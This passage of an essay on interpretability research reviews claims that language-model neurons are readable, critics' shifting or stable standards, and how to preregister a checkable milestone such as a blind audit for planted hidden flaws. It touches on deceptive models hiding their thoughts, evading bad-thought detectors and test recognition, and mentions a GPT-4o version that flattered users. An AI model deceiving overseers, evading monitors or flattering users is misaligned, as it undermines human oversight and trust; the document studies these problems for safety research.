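The step from 70% to 90% involves both a newer, much larger model and the switch to poles, which matters little for GPT-2 XL because its neurons' activations rarely fall far below zero. So the change of model accounts for at most 20 of the 88 points between the two famous numbers.

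Suppose a neuron is active on 10 words in a test text of 100, always with the same strength. Six are about knots in rope, two are about the speed of ships, which sailors measure in knots, and two are about weddings, where people "tie the knot". A labelling model gives the neuron the label "knots in rope". Using this label, the model correctly predicts activity on the six rope words, misses the other four, and wrongly predicts activity on four more words, such as "string". The correlation between the predictions and the activity is about 0.56, so the neuron fails the 2023 test.

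This neuron passes the new test because it has one main function and two small offshoots. It failed the old test partly because its label was poor, and a longer label that mentioned ships and weddings would have scored better. But a better label doesn't settle whether the neuron is monosemantic. Weddings and the speed of ships are different concepts, and under the usual definition, a neuron that responds to both is polysemantic, no matter how well anyone can explain why it does.

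### "A major moment", or fine

The most enthusiastic reactions came from people outside interpretability. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the essay might "be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". Ball thought the day might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning, but conceded in Hyperdimensional that Cammarata may well be wrong, or right about his discovery and wrong about what it means. Evžen Wybitul wrote online that half of the posts came from OpenAI staff who didn't work on interpretability and treated the essay almost as a religious event, and the other half came from interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who said it was fine.

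Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thought the essay defined a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. The knot neuron shows why this complaint is reasonable, since few neurons will fail to qualify as having a single meaning if any chain of associations counts as related.

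Nanda's other objection would apply even if the 90% figure were exactly right. He told Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might form part of a plan to take over the world when active together with one for socks. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain each other, as in a crossword, so the work should get easier as researchers explain more of the network. He calls the most optimistic version of this, in which reading neurons might be most of what interpretability needs, highly speculative.

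Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. It sells interpretability tools, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

### Tests since October

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper Goodfire published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". They divide a neuron's work into modes, which are the different roles it plays in different circuits. Some neurons have one mode and others have several, such as a neuron that is mostly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They also tested whether their descriptions could predict a neuron's activity, and used random directions as a baseline. Both are sensible responses to the worry that themes are invented afterwards, since researchers who found equally good themes in random directions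 would not have discovered anything about neurons. However, the descriptions predict strong activations, and Bricken and colleagues had warned in 2023 that muddled neurons can look clean if researchers examine only those.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, tested the idea independently of Goodfire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they judged neurons by what they add to the model's output as well as by what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks mixed if judged only by these inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases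 they sampled.

This supports Cammarata's general view but doesn't replicate the 90% figure. It uses yet another definition, under which a neuron can respond to any number of unrelated things as long as its effect makes sense.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and effects and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did better than searching for keywords or similar texts, but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder latents had also done worse than trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's test. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that researchers had deliberately altered. Using neurons requires neither labelled examples nor a second network.

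Another Goodfire study shows that readable neurons are still far from explaining a whole model. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons that repeatedly work together in Llama 3.1 8B. They found one group of six, spread over six layers, that makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". Removing the six changed the probability of the model's preferred next word by 0.42 on average. Keeping those six, plus four neurons that are almost always important, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers changed it by only 0.08.

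Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others compensated. Someone who switched them off one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

Shilov and colleagues tested ten million new prompts and found a group that explained the contribution of at least one layer in 10.3% of them, compared with 3% for a random baseline. Only 3.3% of prompts had a group that explained twelve or more of the model's 32 layers. Most of the groups complete common phrases or suppress particular words, and just 3.7% retrieve information or compute something. The researchers note that their method examines only the last word of each prompt and probably misses a lot, so 10.3% is not an upper limit. The 10.3% figure still measures something closer to what safety researchers want than the 90% figure does, because a person can know the main job of nearly every neuron and still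 be unable to say why the model answered as it did.

*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) also provides evidence against neurons, from an older kind of network. It tested AlexNet, an image model from 2012. AlexNet's most important neurons gave less complete explanations than its principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most, and people found the neurons harder to understand. Cammarata could reply that he expects muddled neurons in old designs, but the result still limits how broadly the claim that neurons were "already" readable can apply.

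### What happened to "monosemantic"

Cammarata uses the V shape to correct the standard for calling a neuron monosemantic. The word still means responding to a single concept, but he argues that researchers had named the wrong concept. His audit also loosens the standard, because a pole can pass even if it has offshoots that a strict reader would count as separate concepts. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls monosemanticity "almost the wrong question" and replaces the old standard altogether by asking what a neuron lets through and what it keeps out.

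He announced all this and explained it at length, so he did not move a goalpost under the strict definition. But comparing 1.7% with 90% without giving the definitions, as IBTimes UK did with a rounded 2%, hides a change of standard. It is fairer to compare the 1.7% with Cammarata's own figure of 70% for GPT-2 XL, though even that comparison needs a note about the definition.

The most damaging result for autoencoders appeared months before the essay. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, so researchers need no more neurons than latents to describe what a model is doing. Unlike autoencoder latents, neurons are the model's own parts, so there is no reconstruction error and nothing is missing from the list. Olah's old hope of a finite list to check is easier to meet with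 neurons, although Nanda's socks example shows that checking each item separately would not be enough.

There were still good reasons to work on autoencoders. In the one-layer model of 2023, latents scored far higher than neurons in blind ratings, and Cammarata's theory does not require tiny models to be readable. Neurons of this kind also exist only in some parts of a language model. Attention heads have none, and neither does the running total to which every layer adds its results, which is where Anthropic trained its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet. But if the 70% figure holds up, most neurons in GPT-2 XL already had one main meaning in 2023, and researchers misread the low score that discouraged them from studying neurons, which was due more to GPT-4's labels and the pass mark than to the network.

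## How critics have changed their standards

Supporters of interpretability sometimes describe its critics as retreating through five positions. Critics first said that nobody could understand a neural network. After researchers explained parts of small networks, critics objected that these were only toy models. Once the methods worked on commercial models, critics said that the findings weren't useful, then that simpler methods did just as well, and most recently that the tools aren't reliable enough.

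Treating "the critics" as one group can combine the views of people who never agreed with each other. If one person had made all these moves without explaining them, it would be a very clear case of moving the goalposts. Checking whether any critic did this requires the same four entries for each critic as for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks, who called Google DeepMind's change of aim foreseeable, has been publishing his doubts for years. In *Open problems in AI X-Risk*, Woodside and Hendrycks (2022) rated areas of safety research and gave transparency, which includes interpretability, their top mark for importance and their bottom mark for tractability. They wrote that success would mean people could use transparency tools to predict how a model would behave in various situations without testing it. They gave finding "special functionality implanted by another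 human" as an example of a goal that the field had set itself and missed.

Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025 came close to that example, since three of the four teams found the aim their colleagues had planted. Two months later, Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers that the returns from interpretability had been "roughly nonexistent". Their article, *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), reviews a decade of methods and cites Google DeepMind's negative result, also from March, but omits the auditing game.

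Hendrycks could reasonably have answered that auditors could also win by searching the training data, but he and Hiscott didn't say this. They also didn't say that finding planted flaws had stopped mattering. This is a bad omission in an article about a track record, but it isn't enough to show that his standard changed.

Hendrycks has been consistent about his larger standard, that interpretability should help people predict a model's behaviour. In 2025 he and Hiscott argued that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Someone relying on such an explanation couldn't predict those cases. The closest thing to a test of this standard came in 2026, when Karvonen, Ong and colleagues found that three interpretability tools didn't help anyone predict how an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

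Hendrycks is less consistent about baselines. He and Hiscott criticize sparse autoencoders for losing to a simple method. They then recommend representation engineering, a method Hendrycks helped develop that looks for meaning in patterns across many neurons. They report that it has made models more honest, harder to attack and able to unlearn dangerous knowledge. They don't say how well simpler methods do at the same tasks, a comparison Casper would have asked for.

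### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, wrote in his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that researchers had no idea what was going on inside large networks, and that finding out wouldn't be enough. Even if they learned that a moderately capable system was planning to kill everyone, he argued, they still wouldn't know how to build a more capable one that wasn't. He added that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses.

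Cammarata's October 2026 claim that most neurons are readable is relevant to the first of these points but barely to the others. Roon, an OpenAI employee, predicted that the news would force even Yudkowsky to lower his "p(doom)", his estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. According to IBTimes UK, Yudkowsky responded with a parable and didn't accept the essay's conclusions. Mowshowitz interpreted him as lowering his estimate slightly.

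His 2022 position would lead one to expect a small change. Suppose a pessimist thinks a good outcome requires that researchers can read models, can turn that knowledge into a safe design, and have enough time to use it. The pessimist gives these steps chances of 10%, 20% and 20%, each assuming the earlier ones succeed, so the chance of a good outcome is 0.4%. If the essay raises the first number to 50%, that chance rises to 2%, and p(doom) falls only from 99.6% to 98%.

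There is no sign here of a changed standard, although the evidence about his response consists of other people's descriptions of it.

### Stephen Casper and Neel Nanda

Casper raised his standard in October 2024. He had already demanded competitive results, and he now demanded a net benefit to safety as well, but he made the change openly and gave reasons.

Woodside and Hendrycks had included a version of his demand for competitive results in a 2022 list of criticisms of transparency research, though they warned that they didn't necessarily agree with every item. One criticism was that people worried about deceptive or sabotaged models should work on detecting them directly. Another was that progress in machine learning depends on measurement, and that transparency research had no metrics while the detection of sabotaged models did. Researchers who published autoencoder papers in 2024 could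 therefore have anticipated the demand.

Nanda leads an interpretability team but criticizes strong claims about the field. In May 2025, he wrote that he had once seen interpretability as a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, perhaps the only one, but that he now disagreed. Seventeen months later, he objected to Cammarata that nobody could guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does, Hindustan Times reports. He had raised the same worry about reliability long before he saw the neuron results.

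| | Standard beforehand | Result | Standard afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Predict behaviour without testing; the field had also failed to find planted flaws (2022) | Three of four teams find a planted flaw (March 2025) | Explanations must cover rare cases, and methods must beat simple baselines (May 2025) | None announced; planted flaws go unmentioned |
| Yudkowsky | Understanding a model would not be enough to make AI safe (2022) | Most neurons may be readable (October 2026) | Apparently the same | None |
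| Casper | Results competitive with other methods (May 2024) | Three of his ten predictions come true | A net benefit to safety as well (October 2024) | Raised, with reasons |
| Nanda | Highly reliable safeguards are probably out of reach (May 2025) | Most neurons may be readable (October 2026) | A complete picture is hard to guarantee | None |

### Five objections at once

None of these four people went through the five positions in order. Hendrycks comes closest to having held all five, but he held them at the same time. In their May 2025 article, he and Hiscott argue that a full explanation is probably unachievable, that much of the work used relatively small models and might not scale, that the research has produced almost nothing of value, that autoencoders performed worse than a simple baseline, and that several methods are unreliable.

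The argument for the oldest objection is about compression. A leading model's file takes up terabytes and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, so a one-paragraph explanation would be at least a billion times smaller than the model. If such a short summary were possible, the argument goes, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything a model does, but a much weaker one against answering one question at a time, since most of the file may be irrelevant to that question.

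Christopher Potts, who works on interpretability at Stanford, gives a different reply to the claim that interpretability is impossible in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists haven't given up on understanding. His essay lists the sceptical views he often meets. In August 2025 these still included the claim that interpretability is impossible, alongside the complaint that it hasn't helped with safety. So critics were still making the objection from the supposed first stage after the later objections had appeared.

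The view that accuracy and interpretability conflict predates neural networks like today's. Woodside and Hendrycks quote the statistician Leo Breiman, who stated it in 2001. Questions about usefulness and reliability came up together. The essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* discusses a method that draws pictures of what a neuron responds to, with consecutive sentences questioning whether it is useful and whether it is reliable.

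The story of moving goalposts may seem true because results determine which objection gets attention. Nobody can complain that a method loses to a simple baseline until there is a method to compare. Once researchers had scaled up to a commercial model, critics worried about scale had less to object to, and those worried about usefulness got more attention. Observers who don't keep track of who raised which objection will mistake these different critics for a single critic who is never satisfied.

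Holding five objections at once has a similar drawback, though. When researchers answer one, the critic still has four more. A critic can do this without changing any standard, but the researchers can reasonably ask how much each answer would have counted. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't say how their opinion of the field would have changed if, for example, autoencoders had beaten the baseline.

Critics can avoid some of the suspicion that they are moving the goalposts by using a standard that the field set for itself. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, by the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), does this with Goodfire's neuron research. The writer praises the work, then returns to a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse engineering might explain current safety problems and perhaps even anticipate those of models that didn't exist yet. That test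 is demanding, but it was set years before the November 2026 critique.

### When a success counts as interpretability

Some disputes are about whether a result counts as interpretability. If a probe catches harmful requests or a steering vector repairs a safety test, a sceptic can reply that this is useful engineering but doesn't involve understanding the model. Potts has met a general version of this objection, that interpretability is "merely analysis" and improving a model is something else. He replies that this defines the field too narrowly, and points out that the best interpretability techniques tend to be ones people can use directly to improve models.

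Some interpretability discoveries have led to better models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see which parts of an image mattered to a network and used it to build a better image classifier. More recently, researchers found components that help language models continue repeated patterns, which led to better designs for another type of model. It would be odd to count these discoveries as interpretability but exclude the improvements they led to.

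But Potts also defines the field very broadly, counting informal, improvised analysis of how networks behave as interpretability work. He then finds such analysis behind all major innovations in AI, so by his definition interpretability can hardly fail. Woodside and Hendrycks had already rejected such a broad definition in 2022, when they wrote that transparency did not include everything that helps people understand models better, such as studies of how abilities grow with scale. Because they set this limit in advance, they can apply it now without changing their standards.

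Potts himself uses a narrower definition of interpretability when he discusses safety. His example is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, found the causes by free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody used an analysis of circuits or activations, so Potts doesn't count the fix as a success for interpretability and concedes that he has no safety success to cite. Yet earlier in the essay he had counted free-form analysis as interpretability. The inconsistency weakens his own case, which suggests that he wasn't using it to win the argument.

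Samuel Marks, the lead author of Anthropic's auditing game, excludes some probes from interpretability, though not out of scepticism. If researchers use a probe only to classify inputs and learn nothing from the direction it finds, he treats it as a baseline from outside the field. By this rule, Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests was not an interpretability success, and the fact that the autoencoder performed worse than the probe counts against the field as a whole.

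People can reasonably class the probe as an interpretability method or as an ordinary classifier, provided they keep to their choice. A sceptic who calls it "just a classifier" when it works can't later cite its failures as failures of interpretability. Likewise, supporters can't claim the probe as a success for interpretability and also say that autoencoders lost only to an ordinary classifier.

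### Baselines that turn up later

Critics also lower their opinion of an old result when somebody finds a simpler method that does about as well. Suppose an autoencoder solves 90% of a set of problems, and the best known alternative solves 50%. A year later, somebody tries a keyword search and it solves 88%, which shrinks the autoencoder's advantage from 40 points to 2. Critics who now dismiss the autoencoder because of the search have changed their standard if they had originally asked only whether it could solve such problems at all, but not if they had always asked how much it added.

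Marks described two possible conclusions to draw from such cases while discussing Google DeepMind's negative results in 2025. The first is that the task was less impressive than it looked, so the result is weaker evidence that autoencoders in particular are useful. The second is that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than people thought, which makes the whole field less important. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the baseline.

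In the auditing game, the strong baseline was a search of the training data by meaning. Nearly all that Marks concluded from this was that people can learn more about training data without interpretability than he had realised. In another case, linear probes also detected the misleading patterns in data that autoencoders had found. Because the researchers learned something from the probes, he thought most of the credit moved from autoencoders to probes, which are also an interpretability method.

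His third example was his own work applying an autoencoder to the classifier of biographies, where deleting the gendered words also worked well. Marks admitted that the task was easier than he had expected, and that he was now less confident the method would succeed on harder ones. But he thought the reason for developing it still held. Sometimes people know that a model relies on the wrong thing but can't collect examples that separate it from the right one. For instance, a model might tell people what they already believe, and its overseers may struggle to find cases where that differs from what the model itself believes.

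Another participant doubted that this would come up much in practice if developers put as much effort into collecting examples as into interpretability. Equal effort on data collection is another baseline proposed after the fact, but it's a fair one, because autoencoders are expensive and the money could go into better data.

Marks also questioned a test after his side had lost it. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not have beaten Google DeepMind's probe, so the test was weak evidence of whether autoencoders find real concepts. Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, and that losing by a wide margin still looked bad. Marks quoted his earlier writing about wanting applications that need only a little insight into a model, to show that he had held his view before the result. Some of the quotations came from private messages to Nanda, which Nanda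 could check but other readers couldn't.

Some of the baselines that arrived late could have come earlier. A commenter in the same discussion recalled experiments from 2023 in which subtracting the average activations of one group of examples from those of another gave a direction that worked very well for both steering and classification. The results ended up in one figure of a longer paper. Anthropic later used essentially the same method on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

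Baselines can also get worse. One of the Google DeepMind researchers pointed out that people can now answer many questions about a model's behaviour without looking inside it, but that this may not last. If models learn to hide more, an interpretability method that now seems unnecessary could become valuable again without improving. Critics who discount a result because a strong baseline exists should be ready to revise that judgement upward if the baseline stops working.

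### Answering a stronger claim

Critics can also make a result look like a failure by comparing it with a promise that nobody made. Nanda did something like this in his May 2025 post and then corrected it. He set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the only reliable way to detect deception in advanced AI, which he took from Amodei's essay of the previous month. On a closer reading, he found that Amodei had not explicitly made a claim that strong. He added a note saying so, apologised, and changed the framing but kept the arguments.

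Nanda's arguments still mostly hold after the correction because he also disputes a weaker claim, that interpretability is one realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The claim is appealing because a deceptive model can give whatever answers its overseers want, while faking its internal processes seems much harder. Nanda called this reasoning an isolated demand for rigour because it holds only one method to a strict standard. People reject behavioural tests because a clever model could pass them deceptively, but they excuse interpretability's problems, such as superposition and errors in its tools, which may be just as serious.

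He suggested using several imperfect methods together. If two methods each miss 20% of deceptive models and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% get past both. Five such methods together would miss about 0.03%. But if every method misses the same models, using five is no better than using one. Interpretability can therefore be useful even when it is no more accurate than a behavioural test, if it makes different mistakes.

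Writing about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, Nanda suggested in a footnote that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Amodei's goal for 2027 was to reliably detect *most* model problems. A critic who judged that goal by the 99.9% standard would repeat Nanda's original mistake.

Hendrycks and Hiscott describe Google DeepMind's change in priorities differently in the two versions of their article. On the website, they write that the company's researchers were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which is what the March 2025 update announced. In the newsletter, they write that the company was giving lower priority to mechanistic interpretability as a whole, which overstated the change. The team did give up its goal of complete reverse engineering in December, but that later announcement doesn't make the newsletter's description accurate.

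### Asking more of tools for more capable models

Critics have a good reason to raise their standards as models become capable of more harm. Suppose an audit misses 10% of dangerous models. If dangerous models are equally common in a newer generation but could do a hundred times as much damage, the audit would have to miss only 0.1% of them to keep the expected harm the same. A critic who accepted the 10% miss rate in 2024 and rejects it for the newer models may therefore be applying the same limit on expected harm.

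A tool that used to work may also fail on more capable models. If researchers validated a lie detector only on models that cannot hide their thoughts, they have not tested it on the problem that matters most. The 2022 list from Woodside and Hendrycks already included the criticism that adaptive, self-aware models might get around the honesty techniques of the day. Potts expects behavioural tests to fail eventually too, as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial. When critics ask for tests on models that conceal things, they are raising a need that people on both sides anticipated.

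A bridge inspector faces a similar decision when heavier lorries come into use. If a bridge built for 10-tonne lorries carries them safely, the inspector can still require a new test before letting 40-tonne lorries cross, but can't claim that the bridge never carried 10 tonnes. The same requirement has to apply to the other bridges on the route. Similarly, a critic who wants interpretability tools to work on models that recognise when they are being tested should ask the same of behavioural evaluations.

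A critic's reason for raising the standard also has to fit the timing. Greater capability is a plausible reason if models have recently gained a relevant ability, such as recognising tests, but probably not if the standard rises a week after a tool passes and the same models are in use. Nanda's May 2025 post avoids much of this difficulty by considering superintelligence separately from earlier, less capable systems. He doubts that any known method will be reliable against superintelligence, but he thinks methods that make earlier systems safer are valuable even if they later stop working. He can therefore give a tool full credit for passing on today's models without changing what he would require for superintelligence.

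## How to write a milestone that can be checked

Arguments about whether someone has changed a standard would be much shorter if both sides had written the standard down before the result was known. Other sciences have procedures for this, and their experience shows which parts of a written standard matter most.

### Committing before the data

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes the hypothesis, the test and the pass mark before seeing the data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists adopted the practice later, after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro reports in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) that in a large 2015 replication project, 97% of the original studies had found a statistically significant result, but only 36% of the repeats did. Vaccaro attributes this largely to flexible choices, such as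 which participants to exclude or when to stop collecting data. Researchers can make these choices after seeing the results without meaning to cheat.

In a registered report, the journal also reviews the researchers' plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as they follow the plan. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

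Scheel and colleagues think less selective publication, fewer false positives or both could plausibly explain much of the gap. Part of the gap may also exist because researchers choose the format and may prefer it for ideas they doubt.

Preregistration may do less without a journal's promise to publish whatever the results. Other researchers later matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that had not been preregistered, leaving out registered reports. The preregistered studies had larger samples, but their share of positive results was not lower. So a public plan may not be enough unless someone other than the author has a reason to enforce it.

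### Attempts in machine learning

In 2021, Albanie, Henriques and colleagues ran *The pre-registration workshop* at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, following a small trial in computer vision and a pilot the year before. Researchers submitted papers without results, and reviewers judged the argument and experimental design. The organisers hoped to counter the habit of rewarding the best benchmark scores, which leaves negative results unpublished, so other groups repeat the same failed experiments.

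Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, argued for registered reports in research on language processing. Such reports are hard to organise because they need qualified reviewers. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) points out that plain preregistration needs only a third party to time-stamp a document. AI research venues still did not require preregistration in October 2025, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

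Vaccaro shows why experiments that are easy to run make the problem worse. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just heard, even an irrelevant one. Psychologists call this anchoring. Vaccaro tested whether language models do the same by running 2,430 versions of an experiment, varying the model, the prompt, the question and other details. Some versions showed strong anchoring, some showed none, and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as evidence of a robust effect.

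Interpretability researchers have similar freedom when they choose a layer, a set of latents or a collection of prompts. In Vaccaro's preregistration template, researchers therefore state the exact model version, the full text of the prompts, the rules for discarding answers and how many versions they tried beforehand.

*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) archived its criteria before each experiment, along with a hash of the file, a short code computed from the file's contents that normally changes if the file is edited. It also wrote the conclusion for each possible outcome in advance. All three of its first-stage tests failed, and it designed the next stage around those failures.

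*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) scores each registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. A prediction is unscoreable if the measuring instrument or the intervention turned out not to work. This is more honest than counting a broken test as a pass or a failure, but researchers have to define "not working" beforehand, or they could hide failures by calling them unscoreable.

### When opponents design the test together

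Preregistration commits only the people who sign up to it. Casper's ten predictions, for example, committed him but not Anthropic. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each side's view predicts.

The best-known recent example concerns two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely. This happens in a burst of activity called ignition, in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is especially important. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, and its proponents expect to find this mainly towards the back of the cortex.

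Proponents of two theories of consciousness worked with neutral researchers on the predictions and the criteria for passing or failing. They published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023). The results appeared in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025).

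In the experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Neutral teams recorded their brain activity using three methods. The teams refined the analysis on a third of the data, then tested the predictions on the rest.

Each theory made an important prediction that failed. Workspace theory predicted one burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture appeared and another when it disappeared, but the researchers found only the first. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony.

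Neither side gave up its theory. The workspace theorists replied that participants may never have paid conscious attention to a picture's disappearance, since it carried no useful information, and gave more weight to the burst that did occur. A later defence, *GNW theoretical framework*, argues that the experiment could not test the theory's most central predictions because all the pictures were clearly visible, so there was no unconscious case to compare them with.

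The integrated information theorists blamed the measurements, because only 12 of the electrodes inside patients' brains were in the early visual areas that mattered for their prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, and complained that the neutral teams had relaxed the agreed rule for choosing electrodes.

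The complaint about electrodes is reasonable, since 12 is very few. The workspace theorists can't similarly blame insensitive equipment, because the prefrontal recordings showed a strong response when the same pictures appeared, and other parts of the brain responded when they disappeared. Their point about attention could be right, but it would have been more convincing if they had said before the experiment that their prediction didn't apply to unattended events.

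The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) have since published a *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* in monkeys and mice. The 2025 test recorded two specific failures, which is more than most disputes produce. But the agreement specified which results would challenge each theory, not what its supporters would then give up. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that theorists can respond by changing where in the brain they locate consciousness while keeping the core of the theory.

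An interpretability milestone should state how each side will change its position after each outcome. It should also set a minimum quality for the measurements, so that nobody has to argue afterwards about whether they were good enough.

### Proposals for interpretability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends learning from psychology's reforms, including preregistration and registered reports. A few researchers have made more specific proposals. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) set numerical pass marks before analysing small language models, and credits this with three of its most useful results because the pass marks made failures "sharp instead of negotiable".

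A number is useful only if the claim behind it is clear. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers identify a stable part of the model, predict what will happen when they intervene on it, and state what would count as failure. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if any were false.

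*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that, before running an evaluation, researchers register how well they expect a system to do against the baseline. Korznikov and colleagues offer their partly random autoencoders as a standard comparison for new designs.

The goal itself can also be testable. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals. That definition is broad, but it lets outsiders ask for a prediction.

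Most of these proposals would improve individual studies in which researchers test their own claims. A milestone for the whole field also needs testers and judges that both supporters and critics accept.

### Ten things to fix

The table below lists ten things to specify and fills them in for an imaginary milestone, a blind audit at the end of 2027. The audit uses the basic idea of the auditing games but adds many more models and an agreed pass mark.

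| What to fix | Entry for the imaginary milestone |
|---|---|
| Claim | Auditors with access to a model's internals find more than 90% of hidden flaws, and clearly more than auditors without access |
| Models | Copies of whichever open model ranks highest on a named index on 1 June 2027 |
| Hidden flaws | 103 copies with one flaw each, all different, and 103 clean copies |
| Allowed tools | Both teams may chat with the model, read its written reasoning and retrain it through an online service; one team also gets its activations and internal settings; neither gets the data used to plant the flaws |
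| Baseline | The team without access, with equal time, computing power and AI assistance |
| Pass mark | The team with access misses at most 5 flaws and finds at least 10 percentage points more than the other team, with less than a 5% probability of so one-sided a result by luck |
| False-alarm limit | The team with access wrongly accuses at most 5 of the 103 clean copies |
| Judge | Three people whom both sides accept and who work for neither |
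| Date | Audits finish by 1 December 2027, and the judges publish the result by 31 December |
| Concessions | A signed statement of what supporters and critics will each accept after every possible outcome |

Independent testers prepare the copies. They draw the flaws at random from a long list written by both supporters and critics, and give the judges a sealed record of which flaws they drew. The tools' developers may see a few practice examples but not the list.

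The testers also retrain the clean copies, using harmless material and training for about as long as they did on the flawed ones. Otherwise a tool could succeed by detecting that a model had been retrained, without identifying its flaw. The testers give some of the clean copies odd but harmless habits, so that auditors can't treat every oddity as a flaw.

Two teams of similar skill then audit every copy separately. For each copy, a coin toss decides which team gets access to the internals, so the team with access varies between copies and neither team's talent can explain the overall difference. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the general rule of keeping conditions identical except for the thing under test. It also recommends that researchers disclose any support from companies whose products they are evaluating.

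Each team has at most four hours to either declare the copy clean or name one flaw. Teams may name only one because an auditor with ten guesses could list ten common flaws and be right by chance. The judges compare the answers with the sealed record without knowing which team had access.

Two teams each audit 206 copies, with up to four hours per audit, so the test takes up to 1,648 hours, close to a working year for one person. AI agents could do most of the auditing. Designing 103 different flaws would probably be the hardest part.

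### Why twenty models are too few

Suppose auditors find 18 of 20 hidden flaws, a success rate of 90%. Twenty models are too few to estimate the true rate very precisely, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 68% to 99%. If the true rate were at the low end of that range, auditors would find 18 or more flaws only about one time in forty. If it were at the high end, they would find 18 or fewer about as rarely. The result is therefore compatible with a tool that misses almost a third of flaws and with one that misses about one in a hundred.

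If a tool finds 90% of flaws, its chance of finding n in a row is 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.2% for 28 flaws and 4.7% for 29. Auditors therefore need 29 successes in a row to support a claim of 90% reliability at 95% confidence. To support a claim of 99% reliability, they need 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

By the same calculation, five successes in a row are enough to support the claim that a tool finds most flaws, since a tool that finds only half of them would have about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of doing that. Anyone testing Amodei's 2027 goal to "reliably detect most model problems" would have to decide whether "reliably" requires more than that.

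All this assumes that each model is a separate test. If the testers plant the same flaw in four copies, an auditor who works it out in one copy may then find it in the other three. The largest set of flawed models described earlier had 56 models but only 14 hidden behaviours. An auditor who found all 14 would have shown, at 95% confidence, only that their reliability was at least about 81% (0.81¹⁴ is roughly 5%).

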